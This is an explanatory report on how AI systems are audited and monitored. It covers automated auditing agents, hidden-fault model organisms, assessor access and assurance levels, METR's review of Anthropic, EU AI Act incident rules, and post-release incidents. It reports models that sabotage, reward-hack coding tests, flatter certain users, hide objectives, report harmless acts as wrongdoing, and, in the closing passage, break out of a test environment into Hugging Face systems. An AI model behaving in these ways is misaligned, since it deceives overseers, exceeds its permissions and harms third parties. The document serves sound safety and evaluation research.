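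In a trial with 14 models and 111 seed instructions, some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing, a behaviour that Anthropic had already described. When researchers varied the scenario, models sometimes tried to report supposed wrongdoing that was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm.

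An agent can explore far more conversations than people could, but it starts from ideas that people supply. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions and advises researchers to spend most of their time brainstorming new ones. It also made the simulated situations more realistic, partly by making opportunities for misconduct less obvious. In tests of Claude models, this roughly halved how often they mentioned being tested. But some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they had not noticed the opportunities. A lower score could therefore mean that the test had become worse at provoking the behaviour.

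In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seed instructions, but its final reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The evidence against the other two models was in the conversations, and Petri had usually flagged it there, but it disappeared when the agent combined the results. For example, if ten conversations out of 2,000 receive the worst score, 10, and the rest average 3, the overall average is only 3.04. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours.

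### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. One technique, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into "features" that often correspond to recognisable topics. These features can point to behaviour the model has not yet shown in conversation, but someone still has to interpret them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. An investigating agent that could only chat with the model discovered this in one of 16 attempts. When the agent also had a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. Two methods that used no internal data succeeded 15 times each.

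Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the agent discover this. The agent succeeded by making the model write the next message from an imaginary user. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated employees of different companies.

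### Planting a fault for auditors to find

Search methods are hard to judge on ordinary models because nobody knows how many problems there are to find. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the systems that had scored its answers during training. They then gave four teams different levels of access to the model. Three teams discovered the objective. The fourth team, which did not, had no access to the model's internals or training data.

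*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent. A single agent succeeded in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Just four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴), so the agents either tended to make the same mistakes or found the right answer without recognising it. The most important tools were searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agent, so 42% may overestimate the success rate on unfamiliar models.

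AuditBench tests many more faults. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

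| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue ordinary text | 58.0% |
| Making it write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening of its reply and letting it continue | 51.6% |
| Reading conversations that Petri had generated | 30.9% |
| Altering its internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the three best tools. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the success rates of all three tools fell to about 35%, no better than ordinary chat. The agent never tried to make the model continue ordinary text in two thirds of the runs where it could.

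The investigating agent did not always reach the right answer when it had useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problems. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Altering a model's activity to encourage honesty often made it confess to faults it did not have, so the agent wasted time investigating them.

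Even the best result, 58%, was achieved under generous conditions. The agent knew there was something to find, and it was counted as successful if just one of its ten guesses was right. An auditor of an ordinary model would have to investigate all ten guesses and might find that none was true.

### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

Planted faults can be artificially easy to find because researchers usually create them by training a model intensively on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 such models with their versions from before the training. The differences in internal activity revealed the subject of the training, even when the models were processing unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects and would probably leave much weaker traces.

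In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian dishes in conversations about food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Even so, the success rates of tools for reading the models' internals varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, which is more realistic, and generally much harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

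Planted faults can also be artificially hard to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that developed this behaviour by itself might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the auditors' methods and become harder to catch.

Training can damage a model in ways that hide its faults. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that followed a secret rule when deciding whether to buy a car. Training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and some gave no explanation even when asked. The researchers retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, and one tool for reading internal activity tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most general ability.

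They found a similar pattern with medical biases, such as a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. An investigating agent tended to do better on models that had kept more of their original abilities and style. This is compatible with Szablewski and colleagues' results, because a realistic model may contain fewer traces of special training but also answer an auditor's questions more clearly. Which effect matters more will depend on the auditor's tools.

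These differences matter if assessors want to estimate how many problems they have missed. Suppose an auditor finds 60% of the planted faults in a model and also finds nine natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there should be about 15 natural faults in total, six of them still undiscovered:

**estimated total = natural faults found ÷ share of planted faults found**

In AuditBench, the tools' average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If assessors found nine natural faults, the higher rate would imply a total of about 18 and the lower rate about 41. The researchers do not know which group more closely resembles real models, so assessors cannot yet rely much on such an estimate.

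Tests with planted faults also cannot show how often auditors would find a problem that nobody had imagined. The auditor does not know about the planted fault, but somebody else thought of it and knew how to produce it.

### Skill, background and time

There is little evidence on how much red teaming results depend on who does the testing. A tester can attempt each planted-fault game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic also considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. The human who identified all three saboteurs does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, so a less experienced person might not have found them all in two hours.

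Testers' backgrounds probably determine which problems they find as well as how many. A tester needs some familiarity with Arabic script to think of checking whether an image-cropping program ignores it. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical questions, and add that most testing is still in English.

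AI auditors are easier to compare because researchers can restart them without any memory of the answer. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for cheating on impossible programming tasks. They tried four combinations of auditor and target and ran about 20 audits under each condition. Higher scores on a scale from 1 to 10 meant more cheating.

Giving the auditor real software to imitate lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Giving it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase also appeared when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract, which suggests that it mainly benefited from being told what to look for, and nobody can tell it that when the risk is unknown. The extra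 material had no consistent effect on the two other behaviours in the study, and the benefit of the records disappeared when the researchers described the cheating differently.

Red teaming began as a way for military planners to question their own assumptions, and Majumdar and colleagues think its use in AI has become too narrow. They want testers to look beyond the model and to go beyond "static, single-turn automated testing", in which each test is one prompt and one reply. AuditBench offers some support for using multi-turn tests. Agents that had read Petri's longer conversations discovered one of AuditBench's behaviours, agreeing with users who were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat.

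### Can a standard require an open-ended search?

Many security experts think red teaming can become more systematic. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked possible improvements to AI security, and specifications for rigorous red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for a company that sells red teaming, and independent reviewers checked it for bias. The ranking shows that experts want such specifications, but it does not test whether the specifications would help find more problems.

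One good argument for standardizing open-ended testing is that a company can otherwise claim to have met the Code of Practice's requirement for it after a few hours of casual prompting. Majumdar and colleagues accept that testers could structure and automate much of what is now called red teaming, but they reserve the term for work that requires "an alchemist mindset", a phrase from an earlier study of red teamers.

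The opposite view is that any standard for red teaming will turn into another checklist. AuditBench shows how this could happen. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. They identified one behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents without the summaries. Petri's standard instructions mostly concerned opportunities for serious sabotage, so they drew attention away from a behaviour that ordinary conversation would have revealed.

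Slater and colleagues' results create a further difficulty for standards that use Petri. If a standard let companies configure Petri as they liked, they could choose settings that produced low scores. If it prescribed the settings and seed instructions, developers could train their models to do well in those situations. Anthropic has moved Petri's development to an independent nonprofit, Meridian Labs, which makes the tool more credible but does not solve this problem.

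A standard could avoid some of these problems by regulating how assessors search without specifying what they look for. It could require a minimum amount of time, people from several relevant fields, permission to pursue unexpected findings, and a human who reads the most worrying conversations. It could also require assessors to publish what they tried and add each new problem to the ordinary tests. Those tests would become a growing checklist, which is useful as long as the open search continues alongside it.

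These rules would still measure effort rather than skill, so an incompetent team could follow them all. Regulators could test skill by giving auditors models with secretly planted faults and publishing how many each auditor finds. Each test would need new faults, planted in several ways, and some harmless models to show which auditors raise false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues' experiment suggests that auditors could complete such a test quickly. However, usually only the developer can train a fault into its newest model, so regulators would need its cooperation to test auditors on the systems that matter most.

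## How much depends on who does the assessment and what they can see?

Like regulators, outside assessors of leading AI models need the developer's cooperation. Most see only what the developer agrees to show them, and the developer usually chooses the assessor.

### What each kind of access allows

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* distinguishes three kinds of access to an AI system. With *black-box* access, an assessor can send inputs to the system and read its outputs, as any user can. *White-box* access adds the model's weights and its intermediate calculations, called activations. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how people built and run the system, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's test results. Brundage and colleagues add *grey-box* access, a partial view that might include the probability of each possible next word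 or the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Assessors who see only outputs struggle to generalise from the cases they try, cannot study a system's components separately, and learn little about how to fix a failure.

This argument is weakest for accuracy. An assessor can count a chatbot's wrong answers without seeing its weights, given good questions and someone who knows the answers. Paul and Nandy's 500 questions were enough to show that the financial advice chatbot had become less accurate, but not that the company had rebuilt its document collection. An assessor who can only query the model also has trouble finding out whether the test questions were in its training data, or whether customers get the same model. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers switch to weaker models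 when their servers are overloaded, without telling evaluators.

Access matters more for robustness. White-box testers usually find more failures, because they can calculate an attack instead of guessing. Formal verification is impossible without the weights. For language models, assessors may also need a version without safeguards, or permission to retrain the model. A chatbot that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of it, and assessors cannot tell whether it is by testing only the public version.

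The evidence on unanticipated risks is mixed. The only team that failed to find the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' study had not seen the model's internals or training data. But the three most successful tools in AuditBench did not use model internals. Outside-the-box access probably helps most with problems the developer has already noticed, because an incident report or a conversation with an engineer can reveal something that would take weeks to find by testing.

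### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to make clear how far readers can rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors examine | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, mostly through black-box access, and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
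| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems with grey-box access, decision records, and staff in several departments | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company is not deceiving them |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
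| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this plus the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections by separate teams | Very little, apart from well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that they tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests and check that staff had followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading general-purpose systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

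In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might be possible during 2027 with enough investment. The main obstacle is that auditors would have to establish that the company has left out nothing important. An employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an engineer can turn off a safety feature in seconds.

One partial solution is to account for all of a company's computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and its records explain 98% of their use over a year. The unexplained 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all year, which could train a substantial model that the auditors have never seen. To rule this out, the records would have to be hard to forge and much more complete.

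Auditors at the top two levels would also have to notice important changes almost as they happen, and do all this without exposing the company's secrets. A company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it, but this still takes too much computation to be practical for large models.

The levels mainly describe how well an audit guards against error and deception by the company. They are a weaker guide to whether the auditors' methods can find a risk nobody has thought of. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even an AAL-3 audit could miss weaknesses that the whole industry shares, such as an unknown flaw in the best available methods for making models behave as intended.

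### Practice at the end of 2025

Few assessments came close to these standards when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few could test models before release, but rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Evaluators rarely or never saw training data or model internals. Companies often declined to promise that they would not train on an evaluator's test questions, and such training could make the test useless the next time.

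Most assessments were done only once, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without giving evaluators a chance to repeat the tests. Most assessors focused on the model. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety culture, and of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

They relied on their own experience where they could find no published evidence. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they know the field well but would benefit if demand grew. They counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and three of the paper's many authors work there. It acknowledged in 2025 that the methods used in its early reviews would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

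### What changed in 2026

Outside assessors gained considerably more access at a few companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which outsiders had seldom been able to examine.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's argument relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising it. A compliance check limited to whether the company had surveyed its staff would have found nothing wrong.

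In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from the same autumn, was based only on the company's internal report. The reviewers worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing from the review.

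### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In the most ambitious assessment of the year, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, which is roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and received free use of Anthropic's models, but took no payment.

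Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had extensive outside-the-box access but not even black-box access to the newest models. The assessment is hard to place on Brundage and colleagues' scale because it lasted about as long as an AAL-2 audit and involved similar interviews, but covered one question and included no tests of those models.

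Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as measurement error. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

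The internal scores of unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there had been one jump but no lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could make that argument.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two, and only a reader with both versions could have noticed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated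 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. However, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

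The reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research at one company could help its competitors speed up theirs. If faster AI development is itself dangerous, safety is also a reason to keep such details private. But the company has a commercial interest in withholding them too, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, but METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". That reliance is a bigger problem here than it would be for a simple measurement, because another expert might have interpreted much of the hidden evidence differently.

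About six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra had argued for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, contends that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify cleanly, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. She says publishing it would also let other scientists judge whether the investigators were competent, and make it harder for a company to hire a friendly investigator. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on confidential access. They would have auditors read sensitive material and publish their conclusions and, at higher levels, let an oversight body inspect the full reports.

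Cotra's approach seems better for unsettled questions, such as how fast AI is accelerating research, where the answer depends mostly on how the evidence is interpreted. Confidential auditing suits narrower claims, such as whether a company ran a test before release. For a question as important as METR's, a second team could read the unredacted evidence and publish its own conclusion, so that readers could at least see whether the first team's interpretation was unusual.

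### Why developers limit access

Companies worry that thieves could steal their secrets from an assessor, and attackers have targeted at least one evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near misses.

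Assessors can reduce this risk by working at the developer's offices or on monitored computers. The developer can also divide its secrets among several assessors, so that none of them knows everything. Companies already use similar arrangements when one inspects another before a merger. A more technical option is a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a chip that runs a test without revealing the model to the assessor or the test questions to the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

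Privacy law may prevent a developer from sharing some data, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain information. The largest developers spend far more on training than any of these audits would cost, so cost is a weaker objection for them, but it is a serious one for small companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that some might abandon a product rather than pay for even a basic audit.

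Under one proposal, an auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. This would give the company an incentive to cooperate, as long as someone independent settles disputes about what counts as a good reason.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

An assessor with full access may still hesitate to publish bad news about a client. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who commonly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

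In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published a randomised trial of a different system. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were far less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

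The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives. It does not show how much random assignment or the common pool would achieve alone, because the researchers introduced the changes together. The repeat measurements may have been essential, since without them an auditor with a guaranteed fee could have invented the readings.

Repeat checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same instrument, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Repeat checks would work for some parts of an audit, such as measuring an error rate on a fixed set of cases. For open-ended searches, the nearest equivalent would be to test auditors on models with planted faults. Assigning auditors at random also requires a pool of qualified auditors, and very few teams can assess the most advanced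 models.

An evaluator that takes no payment from a company can still depend on it. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it acknowledges that several AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that offends a company might lose the access it needs for its next study. There is no sign that this risk softened METR's findings about Anthropic, several of which were unwelcome. A law that guaranteed access would remove the pressure, and would probably do more for nonprofit evaluators than changing who pays.

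Brundage and colleagues discuss funding audits through insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. Insurers have an interest in accurate results because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. The paper does not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from payment by the audited company.

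Financial auditors have rules against depending too much on one client, which often limit that client's share of the firm's annual fees to 10% or 15%. An AI auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Few developers work at the frontier, so a specialist firm would probably have to take other work or operate under a looser limit.

### Inspecting the auditors

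After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Its inspectors could give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether the two reached similar conclusions. The body could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments could appoint members of its board so that no single country controlled it.

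Accreditation would have several tiers, with separate qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risk, because a general certificate in AI auditing would be weak evidence that someone can recognise a dangerous biology experiment. Accreditation would not guarantee good work. Financial auditors, for example, still have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and the public expects more of them than they promise.

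The larger difficulty is finding enough people to accredit. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of leading AI systems. METR had 21 to 50 staff, the British evaluator Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Many other qualified people work for AI companies or own shares in them.

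Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, but let people with a conflict of interest do limited technical work if they disclose the conflict. They also suggest training academic researchers, who often have the technical skills and could use the extra income. Some auditors may also need legal protection, because a company could sue over an honest but damaging report, and the auditor would usually have much less money to defend itself.

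Legally requiring outside assessment before there are enough qualified assessors could make matters worse by rewarding firms that produce quick, shallow reports. The EU's Code of Practice avoids this by excusing companies that search early and find nobody qualified. But while qualified assessors are scarce, that exception may let some of the most capable models reach the market assessed only by their developers.

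## What has come to light only after approval or release?

Some of an AI system's failures will appear only once people use it, no matter who assesses it before release. Post-market monitoring is meant to find these failures early. Mökander and colleagues describe it as one of the two main enforcement mechanisms in the original proposal for the AI Act, alongside conformity assessment.

### How monitoring works

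Monitoring starts with logs. A hospital's nodule detector might record the scanner, the software version, the spots it marked and whether the radiologist agreed. Without the version number, nobody could later tell whether a run of missed nodules began with an update.

Engineers then look for drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. The quickest check needs no correct answers, because it uses only the system's outputs. If a detector normally flags a share *p* of scans, and the hospital takes *n* scans a week, the weekly share should nearly always stay within these limits:

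**p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

For a detector that flags 20% of 400 scans a week, the limits are 14% and 26%. At one hospital, chance alone would push the share outside them about once in seven years, but a maker that monitored 1,000 hospitals would get two or three false alarms a week. A week at 28% would almost certainly reflect a real change, such as a new scanner, a software update or sicker patients, and someone would have to find out which. The detector could also get worse without changing the share of scans it flags, by missing more cancers while flagging more harmless spots.

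Monitoring accuracy directly is much slower. Suppose the share of cancers that the detector finds falls from 90% to 80%. A hospital would need about 70 confirmed cancers to have a four-in-five chance of noticing the drop. At 20 cancers a year, that would take three and a half years. Ten such hospitals pooling their results would need about four months. The real delay would be longer, because some missed cancers are discovered only when the patient develops symptoms.

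Complaints and incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. However, people report only what they notice, and a patient whose cancer was missed does not know it at first.

Someone also has to act on this information, so a good monitoring plan states in advance what will trigger a new assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automatic checks for things that change constantly, such as a product's settings. Automatic checks would have suited the financial advice chatbot that Paul and Nandy studied, because its fabrication rate more than doubled without triggering a new assessment.

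### Articles 72 and 73

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from the use of their products so that they can see when something needs correcting. Providers must base this work on a written plan and include it in their technical documentation, according to the current text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The Commission was originally going to adopt a binding template for the plan, but the European Union's 2026 amendments removed its power to do so, to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

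Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition: an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives them, run from the day the provider (or in some cases the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident:

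| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authorities have seven days to respond with appropriate measures.

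The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025, about eight weeks after the Act's deadline for it (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Hunton, the draft counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. But a provider has to report a drop in accuracy only if it leads to one of the harms in the definition of a serious incident.

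Both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments postponed only the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set the main requirements for them. The articles seem unlikely to achieve much before those definitions start to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Systems already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launches a CV sorter for private employers in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never need a monitoring plan under the Act.

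Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to send one.

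### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that came first:

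| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some found it slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide | No specific test for flattery |

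OpenAI had to choose between the positive numbers and the testers' vague unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI judged the update by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had partly trained it on. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a larger trial would only have measured users' preference for flattery more precisely. The update also combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory, that had each seemed beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

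The release was complete on Friday 25 April. Staff watched user feedback and internal data over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to offer some updates first to volunteers willing to give feedback.

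This was mainly a failure to measure accuracy, in the broad sense of how well a system does its job, because the tests focused more on whether people liked the answers than on whether the answers were good for them. It was also a failure to assess the system as a whole, because the changes were judged separately. OpenAI had anticipated the risk. Its staff had discussed it, its published guidelines discouraged flattery, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A dedicated test would probably have caught the problem.

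It is less clear whether the testers' unease should have been enough to stop the release, because OpenAI does not report how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about half of those updates, their warning was weak evidence of a problem, but if they felt uneasy about only one in 20, ignoring it was a serious mistake. Companies could find out how reliable such warnings are by recording testers' doubts before each release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

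### Waymo and the closed freeway

In November 2026, several of Waymo's driverless cars mishandled a construction closure on a California freeway. Before release, the company had relied on a safety case and other internal checks, and its good crash record came mostly from city streets.

Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, Sataua reported, so it had about six months' warning before the November failures. After California barred its cars from the state's freeways, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to the car news site Carscoops.

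The November incidents were a failure of robustness, because the cars did not keep driving acceptably when construction changed the layout of a road. Waymo may have failed to anticipate this risk before the May incidents, but after them the risk was known. An existing method could probably have caught the fault. Engineers can recreate the May incidents in a simulator or on a closed track, vary the cones, signs, lighting and traffic, and require every new software version to pass. Waymo may well have done something like this, but if so, its variations did not include whatever was different in November.

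The case also shows that a regulator can learn from incidents in which nobody is hurt. Under a definition like the AI Act's, which requires serious harm, Waymo would have had nothing to report. Aviation authorities have collected confidential reports of near misses for decades.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Three incidents, not all of which OpenAI chose to publicise, came to light in different ways.

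In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of the test environment and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the EU's AI Office (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

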